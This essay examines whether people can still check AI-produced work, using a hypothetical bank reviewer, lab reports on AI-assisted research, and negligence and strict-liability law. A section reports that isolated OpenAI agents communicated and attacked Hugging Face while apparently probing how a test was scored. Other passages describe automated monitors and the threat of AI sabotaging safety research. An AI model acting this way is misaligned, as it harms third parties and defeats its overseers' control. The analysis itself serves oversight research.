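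People also check well when they have information the system lacks or are better at the task. The radiologists in the World Economic Forum's article were usually right when they overrode an AI tool, so they could often tell when to disagree. Their record does not show how many of the tool's mistakes, such as missed cancers, they failed to catch.

### Time, attention or skill

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, detecting errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she can do anything about them. To find out where its own review fails, a bank could plant 40 known faults among 2,000 changes and count how many the engineer finds. If she finds only four, the bank could repeat the test with twice as much time for each change. If that makes no difference, it could show her pairs of changes, one sound and one faulty, and ask her to pick the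 faulty one. Because she knows that each pair contains a fault, a lapse of vigilance is unlikely to explain a failure. If she picks correctly only half the time, she is guessing and lacks the skill to judge these changes.

Reviewers who lack time can be given fewer changes or more hours, but either option reduces the savings from using AI. Better displays can also save time, but the one that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested left accuracy almost unchanged, so a lack of speed probably did not limit their participants' accuracy.

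Wolfe and colleagues tested another remedy for poor attention in 2007. They found that short bursts of practice, with many targets and immediate feedback, helped people find rare targets afterwards. Airports use a related method, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. But Wolfe and colleagues also found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target, not worse at telling targets from other things. Planted faults can therefore make a reviewer more willing to report faults again, but they also lead to more false alarms and cannot teach her to see a fault that she would not recognise.

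Training on failures has a similar effect. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Another approach is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this along with other designs that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply given explanations, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The method suits a radiologist, who can read a scan in a few minutes before seeing the software's result. The bank's engineer would have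 to write each change herself first, which would leave the bank little reason to use the AI system.

Lack of skill is the hardest problem to remedy. Explanations are a popular remedy, but the 2024 analysis found that they did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is partly because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, and only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback on whether participants had been right.

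Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same data. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the margin of error includes zero. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided a task between them, but this is also only a correlation.

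Feedback seems the more promising remedy for an overseer who could learn to judge the work, because it would teach her when the system tends to be wrong. But Berger and colleagues point out that the feedback has to be accurate and reasonably quick. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, while the engineer may wait a year for a borrower to complain about a faulty change. If nobody at the bank can tell even then whether a change was sound, she has no feedback to learn from.

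## Whether self-improving AI takes away the ability to check

Self-improvement need not make the bank's engineer worse at catching harmful changes, but it could erode her evaluative ability in five ways:

1. The system produces more work than people have time to review.
2. It uses methods that reviewers never learned.
3. People stop doing the work that taught them to judge it.
4. AI systems take over the reviewing, and people see only what those systems pass on.
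5. Each version of the system helps to build and test the next, so a fault that nobody noticed in one version can affect its successors.

AI companies are the best place to look for these effects, because their researchers already use AI systems to develop new ones. The evidence is mostly self-reported. Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to measure and publish, and outsiders have checked little of it.

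### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see what happens inside such companies. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

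Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The index also does not measure how well people supervised the work. If the bank's engineer told the system to update the interest rules for a new loan and then approved the result, the work could count as AL4 whether she caught 80% of harmful changes or 10%.

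OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### More work than anyone can read

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. If colleagues once needed an hour a day to review an engineer's code, they would now need eight. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines.

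Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers face a similar imbalance. Before June, their agents ran for less time in total than people worked, but by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

Reviewers may still be able to judge what they read when review becomes a bottleneck. If work waits for review, the company loses only time. The danger is that managers remove the delay by letting more changes through unread, as happened at the software company that told its engineers to double their output.

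People can sometimes check a large body of work by its results. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. People could see that the errors had nearly stopped without understanding every fix, but they could not tell from the error count whether a fix had broken something else.

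### Methods that reviewers never learned

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A reviewer can check code that runs 52 times as fast even if it relies on tricks she would never have thought of, because she can time it and run the correctness checks, which Anthropic fixed in advance. An AI system can therefore far outdo a reviewer without taking away her ability to judge the result, provided someone has already defined what a good result is.

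Another Anthropic experiment illustrates how the definition may be incomplete. The company gave a group of agents an open research problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak supervisor's own, and the highest was the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two scores had been 60% and 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

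However, the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought the problem nearly solved. Only a trial under different conditions exposed the limitation, and people can run such a trial without following the agents' reasoning.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to verify. If so, AI systems would not be as far ahead of their reviewers in work that only people can judge, but those reviewers would have no automatic check to help them.

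Anthropic's staff have also seen Claude's code become easier to understand. Many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagreed. Clearer code is easier to review, so their impressions are weak evidence that self-improvement need not make AI's work harder to follow.

### Researchers who stopped writing code

One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them because researchers now ask coding agents instead. Asking an agent saves time, but the sessions also let less experienced researchers watch someone else work out what had gone wrong.

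None of this shows that anyone's judgement has become worse. Neither company has published a test of its researchers' skills, and studies of whether doctors lose skills when they use AI in colonoscopies have had conflicting results. A decline might also take years to appear. Someone who wrote code for a decade can draw on that experience when reviewing Claude's work, but a new recruit who has only ever reviewed code may not gain comparable experience. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs.

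### AI systems that review AI systems

An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had missed.

A similar reviewer could help the bank. The engineer misses 90% of harmful changes. If an AI reviewer caught a third of those, 60% of harmful changes would still get through, and the average cost to borrowers would fall from $45 per change to $30. That is a large improvement, but the harm to borrowers would still equal what the bank saves by using the system.

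But Anthropic's test does not show that Claude would do as well on its own code. The company describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in code they wrote. A model that introduces a bug because it misunderstood the task may misunderstand it again when reviewing. The test also leaves out bugs that people caught, so it cannot show what would happen if Claude replaced human reviewers instead of assisting them.

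AI companies also use AI to judge how well their AI systems work. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and by that measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose. Some outside analysis also depends on AI. Kwa (2026), in which a METR researcher calculates what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies for research output, warns that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

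Anthropic partly tested one of its AI judges. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The judge, a separate Claude model that could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So the judge does not simply favour AI. A stronger test would have compared its verdicts with those of experienced researchers.

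People play an even smaller part in monitoring Anthropic's agents. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens each action before it is taken. That month it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

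Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two records per thousand. Together, these figures imply that a person sees roughly one record in one to two million. Reviewers can manage 50 serious cases a week and may judge them very well, but they depend on the automated system to choose the right 50. They could read a random sample of the other records, but if one in 100,000 contained something serious, a sample of 50 would have only a 0.05% chance of including a serious one.

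### Each version helps to build the next

The blogger astrangeattractor warns in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems doing research could sabotage safety experiments or corrupt the training of future models. A fault could also pass from one version to the next without sabotage, for instance if a model wrote flawed tests for its successor. Anthropic worries that misbehaviour, which is now rare, could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

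Even small losses in the ability to check AI work would add up over several versions. If each new version cut the engineer's catch rate by a quarter, seven versions would take it from 80% to about 11%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, seven versions could arrive in less than a year, though many might not make the work harder to check.

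This part of the argument is still mostly a prediction. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR found that AI on its own cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. People still take part in building each version and have a chance to notice what is wrong with it.

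### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Faster development gives overseers less time to learn what kinds of mistakes a system makes. If borrowers take a year to notice a faulty change and the developer replaces the system every six months, the bank keeps learning about the faults of a system it no longer uses.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

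METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain.

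If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its earlier level. So Anthropic may have been right that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to verify and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report.

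Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the evidence would show other companies how to go faster. He has promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own safety policy. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

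### What people still decide

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train, pause or release a model. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the company's agents produce. These facts are evidence that people remain in charge, but weaker evidence that they can check the agents' work. A bank's chief executive, for example, can decide what loans to offer without being able to judge the software that runs them.

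Interventions are better evidence, because a researcher who corrects an agent has usually noticed that something is wrong. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from the analysis, and those are probably the hardest for people to judge.

The rate at which Anthropic staff correct Claude or take over from it has been falling for a year. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude's code works, but the rate would also fall if people noticed fewer of Claude's mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know how many faults were later found in work that nobody had corrected.

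### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics offers the best chance of checking AI's work without understanding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

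In Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results according to fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. The kernel can also check proofs too long or strange for any person to follow, which only take more computer time.

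Proof checkers have already verified a result that expert reviewers could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on enormous computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal version, which proof checkers had verified by 2014.

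But the kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem means what the author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2. An author who forgets this rule can write a theorem that means something different from the sentence in the manuscript, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Lean will also accept a proof of a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction, even though the theorem applies to nothing.

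A person therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on, and confirm that they match the claim in the manuscript. She also has to check the axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list, in case the author has assumed something that needed proving. She must still decide whether the result is new and matters.

Comparing a formal statement with its manuscript is usually far less work than checking the proof. If all 722 manuscripts had formal proofs and each comparison took an expert two hours, the job would take about 36 working weeks. The Hodge conjecture would take longer, because its statement rests on many layers of definitions that few people know well. Manuscripts without formal proofs still need someone who can follow the argument.

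The bank could borrow the method by requiring the AI system to prove that its changes satisfy a written rule, such as "no loan may charge more than the agreed rate". The engineer would then review the rule instead of the code. She would need to check how the rule defined "the agreed rate", because if it meant whatever figure was in the bank's database, a change that overwrote 6% with 9% would still satisfy the rule. Many other requirements are harder to put into a formal rule. Nobody knows how to write a theorem stating that a new AI model will behave well, so a proof checker offers limited help to researchers who use an AI model to build its successor.

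### Intellectual debt

A mathematician who reads only the statement of a formally verified theorem knows that it is true but not why. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard calls this kind of gap "intellectual debt". In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he compares it to the technical debt that programmers take on when they choose a quick fix and leave the proper repair for later. People took aspirin, for example, before researchers eventually explained how it works. Zittrain expects machine learning to create such debts much faster, because it finds patterns without explaining why they hold.

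One unexplained answer may do no harm if it keeps working. Zittrain is more concerned about many unexplained systems interacting. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's, so each round of changes raised prices by about 27%. Someone who reviewed either rule by itself might have found it reasonable.

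The bank accumulates intellectual debt when it approves changes that work for reasons nobody there knows. If the system writes 100 such changes a month and the engineers have time to explain 40, the backlog grows by 60 a month. If the system's output triples, it grows by 260 a month. The bank could ask the system to explain its own changes, but someone would have to check the explanations. The debt becomes a serious problem when something breaks and the engineers have to understand hundreds of old changes at once.

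### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The attack shows how supervision can fail at a company that builds AI. The main dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and later statements.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
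| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and temporarily shuts down a service it uses for training |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research publish reports on the attack |

OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Reading all the messages and files at 30 seconds each would have taken one person about 73 eight-hour days.

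An overseer would not have needed rare expertise to see that breaking into another company was wrong. Once investigators examined the records, they could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. So the main problem was probably that nobody looked at the right records in time, not that nobody could have understood them. OpenAI responded by strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring to more of the agents' activity, but it still warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

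The new controls did not reduce the amount of AI work for long. In August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Overseers therefore had almost as much work to supervise as before, though it involved models that OpenAI considered less dangerous.

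OpenAI answered for the attack as a company. It published its account and paused some training, and it now faces a Senate inquiry. The attack also prompted the bill that would make companies liable for hacking by their agents. Agents in a test like this usually act without anyone approving each step, so the attack had no engineer's signature on it, unlike a harmful change at the bank.

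## Whether liability helps when the liable person cannot check

Liability can compensate the victim of a harm and give someone a reason to prevent it. It helps with prevention only if the liable person can do something to make the harm less likely. The bank's engineer could once prevent most of the harm by reading each change carefully, but careful reading now prevents very little.

### The Learned Hand test

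In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a company was careless to leave its barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). More precisely, the law requires a precaution when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents, since few precautions prevent every accident.

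Suppose each review takes $10 of the engineer's time, and an unreviewed change causes $50 of harm on average. If she catches 80% of harmful changes, a review prevents $40 of harm, so skipping it is negligent. If she catches only 10%, a review prevents $5 of harm, so skipping it is not negligent and the borrower bears the loss.

The threshold is a catch rate of 20%, at which a review prevents exactly $10 of harm. Below that rate, she can skip reviews without being negligent, even though her contract and the law have not changed.

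Courts normally also require the borrower to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. He can show this if the engineer skipped a review that had an 80% chance of catching the fault, but not if the review had only a 10% chance, even if a statute required it.

The test still applies to the bank's other precautions. If testing each change on copies of old loans costs $10 and prevents $30 of harm, the bank is negligent if it doesn't test. By the same arithmetic, using the system at all is careless, because giving it up would cost the bank $30 per change and spare borrowers at least $45. But courts usually ask how carefully a defendant did something, and much less often whether the defendant should have done less of it. A borrower would also need the bank's own figures to argue that using the system was careless.

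### How an overseer can remain liable

Ordinary negligence law therefore tends not to hold an overseer liable when she cannot evaluate the work. She remains liable only if the law imposes liability without fault, if a statute sets out what she must do regardless of how much it helps, or if a court judges her with hindsight.

Strict liability rarely applies to individual employees, but statutory duties can. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence without a court weighing costs. A law that required the engineer to find every harmful change would put her in breach nine times out of ten. Htin complains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is "mandating a breach of duty".

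Hindsight is a familiar problem in radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin as saying that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out on the scan and they can see it themselves. Berlin also studied lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, and found that they followed new technology sooner and sooner. The first suit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT scanning and four years after MRI. If AI follows the same pattern, juries may have to judge doctors who use it before the profession has agreed what a careful doctor does.

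Htin expects hindsight to do more damage in AI cases. Engineers can reconstruct how a bolt sheared and ask whether anyone should have foreseen it, but when a neural network fails, a court may have little to go on except the outcome. How much the court has to go on depends partly on what records survive. Investigators of the Tempe crash, for example, could reconstruct what the car's software had done almost second by second.

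### Htin's case for a different kind of negligence

Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, gives the example of a hospital whose AI system finds tumours from patterns of pixels that no doctor can see. The burden of checking its output therefore "effectively approaches infinity". The cost of an effective check may be just as unbounded for the engineer. She can read a change for $10, but perhaps no amount of reading would restore her catch rate to 80%.

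Htin would keep negligence as the basis of liability but replace the duty to check outputs with duties that a court can verify:

- The deployer must design the overseer's job around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a risk score, and staff would practise on cases where the system fails.
- The developer must show that its system is robust. If the system causes a harm nobody can explain, the court presumes negligence unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
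- Both must monitor the system and report serious failures to a central database. Once a type of failure is in the database, developers can no longer call it unforeseeable.

These duties apply to organisations that can meet them, which is better than expecting the engineer to see what she cannot. They also become stricter as fixes become cheaper. A carmaker has to recall vehicles, whereas an AI developer can often repair every copy of its software remotely, so under Hand's test it has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place.

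The duties to deployers are less convincing where they assume that better design will restore the overseer's judgement. Htin would treat it as a breach to use an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without aids such as maps of the data the system relied on. But Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations did not significantly improve how well people and AI performed together. A bank could install the required aids and still have an engineer who catches 10%.

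Htin prefers negligence to strict liability partly because he thinks strict liability would burden innovation and make developers pay for misuse by strangers. He also argues that courts have tended to impose strict liability on new technologies at first, then move towards negligence as people understood the risks better. That history could equally support strict liability for AI now, while people still understand the risks poorly. Under his rule, a developer that followed a recognised standard could also escape liability for a system that cost borrowers $45 per change.

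### Strict liability and how much the bank uses the system

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell explained that strict liability gives defendants a reason to do less of an activity that causes harm, even if they have taken every required precaution. They still pay for the harm that remains, so they have to decide whether the activity is worth it. Under negligence, they would pay nothing for that harm and would have no such reason.

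The AI system saves the bank $30 per change on average, but some changes might save $500 and others $5. If the bank is liable only for negligence and has taken all reasonable care, it gains from even a $5 change, although each change costs borrowers $50 on average. If the bank is strictly liable, it makes only changes that save it more than $50.

Strict liability would also give the bank a reason to drop the engineer's review, which costs $10 and prevents $5 of harm. The bank would do better to spend $10 testing each change on old loans, which prevents $30 of the harm. It would then face $10 for the test and $20 in claims, so any change worth more than $30 would be worth making. The bank only needs to know roughly how much harm its changes cause on average, so this works even if nobody understands any individual change.

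### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that strict liability makes sense only if a developer can anticipate the harm, because it can then change the program or buy enough insurance. He doubts that companies could anticipate it. If they cannot, he expects large companies to take the risk and small ones to stay out of the market.

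Strict liability needs less foresight than this objection implies. A car insurer cannot predict which driver will crash, but it can set a premium from past claims. The bank could similarly estimate its liability once enough borrowers had complained. Bathaee's case against strict liability is stronger for a new system with no record, or for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

He proposes that the legal test should depend on how closely people supervise a system and how transparent it is.

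| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | The court asks whether the user was justified in relying on a system he could not understand |
| **Less supervision** | The court asks whether the user or creator took reasonable care in testing, deploying and monitoring it | The user or creator bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency |

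One of Bathaee's examples is a financial institution that uses AI to value homes, then sells investors securities backed by the mortgages. The institution would be liable to an investor who relied on a wrong valuation if its own reliance on the system was unreasonable, perhaps because it had ignored an odd result or had not tested the system properly. Blind reliance could even count as evidence of wilful blindness. Bathaee accepts a rule equivalent to strict liability for black boxes that work alone in dangerous settings, such as medical procedures.

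The scale works poorly when a human reviewer is present but ineffective. The bank's staff cannot see how its lending software reaches decisions, yet the engineer's signature would seem to place the bank in the "more supervision" row, where it has more room to defend itself. The bank could then reduce its liability by paying for a review that catches almost nothing. A court could prevent this by judging supervision on what it catches, which would move the bank down a row as the engineer's catch rate fell.

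### What it takes to make someone check

Economists have also asked whether the user or the developer of an AI system should be liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who can use AI advice to choose between a safe course and one that might harm a client. She can spend resources to check whether the advice is a hallucination, though her check is imperfect. The developer can invest in making the system more accurate, but she cannot see how much it has invested.

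If the user is liable, she has the right incentives to check the system's advice and to choose the safer course when she should, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the user may use the system partly to shift the blame. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable can be better only if it leads her to check. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, liability should move to the developer.

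Their argument concerns systems that rarely need checking, but it also applies to an overseer who can no longer check, because no penalty can induce a check that she cannot perform. In their model, a more accurate system can also stop people from checking while checking is still worthwhile, and a developer can invest less in accuracy because people get better at checking. The model is theoretical, so it shows that these effects are possible but not how large they are.

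Even a capable reviewer becomes harder to motivate as faults become rarer. Suppose each review costs the engineer $10 of effort and her only reason to make it is a penalty for harmful changes that she lets through. The review is worthwhile to her if

(chance that the change is harmful) × (her catch rate) × (penalty) ≥ $10.

If one change in 2,000 is harmful and the catch rate is 80%, the penalty has to be at least $25,000. At a catch rate of 10%, it has to be at least $200,000, twice the harm such a change causes. If the catch rate is 80% but only one change in 20,000 is harmful, it has to be at least $250,000.

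The same arithmetic applies to bonuses. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people working at all grows without limit as the AI system improves. The result generalises a finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises as a conflict between making machines reliable and keeping human vigilance affordable.

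Planting known faults makes the problem easier to manage. If the bank planted a fault in one change in 50, a bonus of $625 for each one found would be enough to keep an engineer with an 80% catch rate reading the changes. The bonus would not help an engineer who cannot recognise the faults.

### When the liable party cannot pay

If the engineer owns only $20,000, a $200,000 penalty also deters her no more than a $20,000 one. In a 1986 article, Shavell called defendants who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". Even with a catch rate of 80%, a review then reduces her expected loss by only $8. Because the review costs her $10, she has no financial reason to do it, even though it would save borrowers $40.

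Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. A developer that could pay only a fifth of the claims against it would treat $50 of harm as $10, so under strict liability it would go ahead with any change worth more than $10. Governments can require such companies to hold enough capital or insurance to cover claims, or can inspect their systems before anyone gets hurt.

Neither remedy fully covers a catastrophe larger than any company or insurer could pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. If one such incident in 100 would lead to a $100 billion disaster, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion for each of the others. Developers would then pay for the risk while they still existed to be sued. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster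 that never occurred.

Contracts have a different limit, because courts may refuse to enforce a supplier's promise to pay more than the client's loss if the supplier's overseers fail. In the model in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the payment has to exceed the loss to make up for failures the client cannot prove, and it has to be larger still when client and supplier rely on the same AI model. Suppose the client could prove 85% of failures with independent checks, but its checking software uses the same AI model as the supplier, and this hides 40% of the failures it would otherwise have proved. The client can then prove only 51% of failures, and the payment has to be nearly twice the loss.

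Bauer argues that English law could settle at either of two ceilings on the payments courts will enforce. If clients expect courts to enforce large promises, those promises distinguish competent suppliers from others, which gives courts a reason to enforce them. That reason disappears if clients expect courts to award only the actual loss, because the promises then no longer distinguish suppliers. With his figures for England, the ceiling rises to four times the loss if expectations start above 1.77 times, and otherwise falls to the loss itself. The ceiling would also fall if suppliers could pay only 1.5 times the loss for long enough, and restoring their insurance later would not raise it.

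These figures depend on strong assumptions. Bauer assumes that courts will treat human skill as an interest worth protecting, which is untested, and that they will do so only where such promises already work. The fourfold ceiling comes from one line of litigation about a default interest rate. Suppliers might avoid the rule by writing the payment as a price adjustment. The ceiling applies to payments agreed in contracts, so it does not limit the damages or fines the bank might have to pay.

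### Jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

Liability also affects what a doctor does when she and an AI system disagree. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which Americans read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor consulted an AI system about the patient's chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the system recommended the standard dose, the average rating was 5.77 for a doctor who accepted the advice and 3.87 for one who rejected it. When it recommended five times the standard dose, the ratings were 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting. Even then, a doctor who overruled the system to follow normal practice was not judged more reasonable than one who accepted its advice.

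Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. The American advantage for accepting standard advice was 0.71 points, down from 1.90. German doctors, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on, showed a similar advantage of 0.72. None of the groups clearly preferred accepting or rejecting unusual advice.

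Radiologists face a stronger version of this pressure. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case of missed brain bleeding, about 56% sided with the patient if the case did not mention AI, 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters if the system had found it.

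Jurors were more lenient when told about the system's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling people how often the AI's all-clear was wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. The order of work also mattered in a later experiment with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75% thought that a radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Recording a first opinion can help people resist wrong advice, so reading the scan first, which protects the radiologist legally, may also make her better at catching the AI's mistakes.

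These were online experiments with short written cases. Participants did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, and the patient had suffered harm in every case. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm usually does not face a jury, so the experiments cannot show whether the law discourages more good decisions than bad ones.

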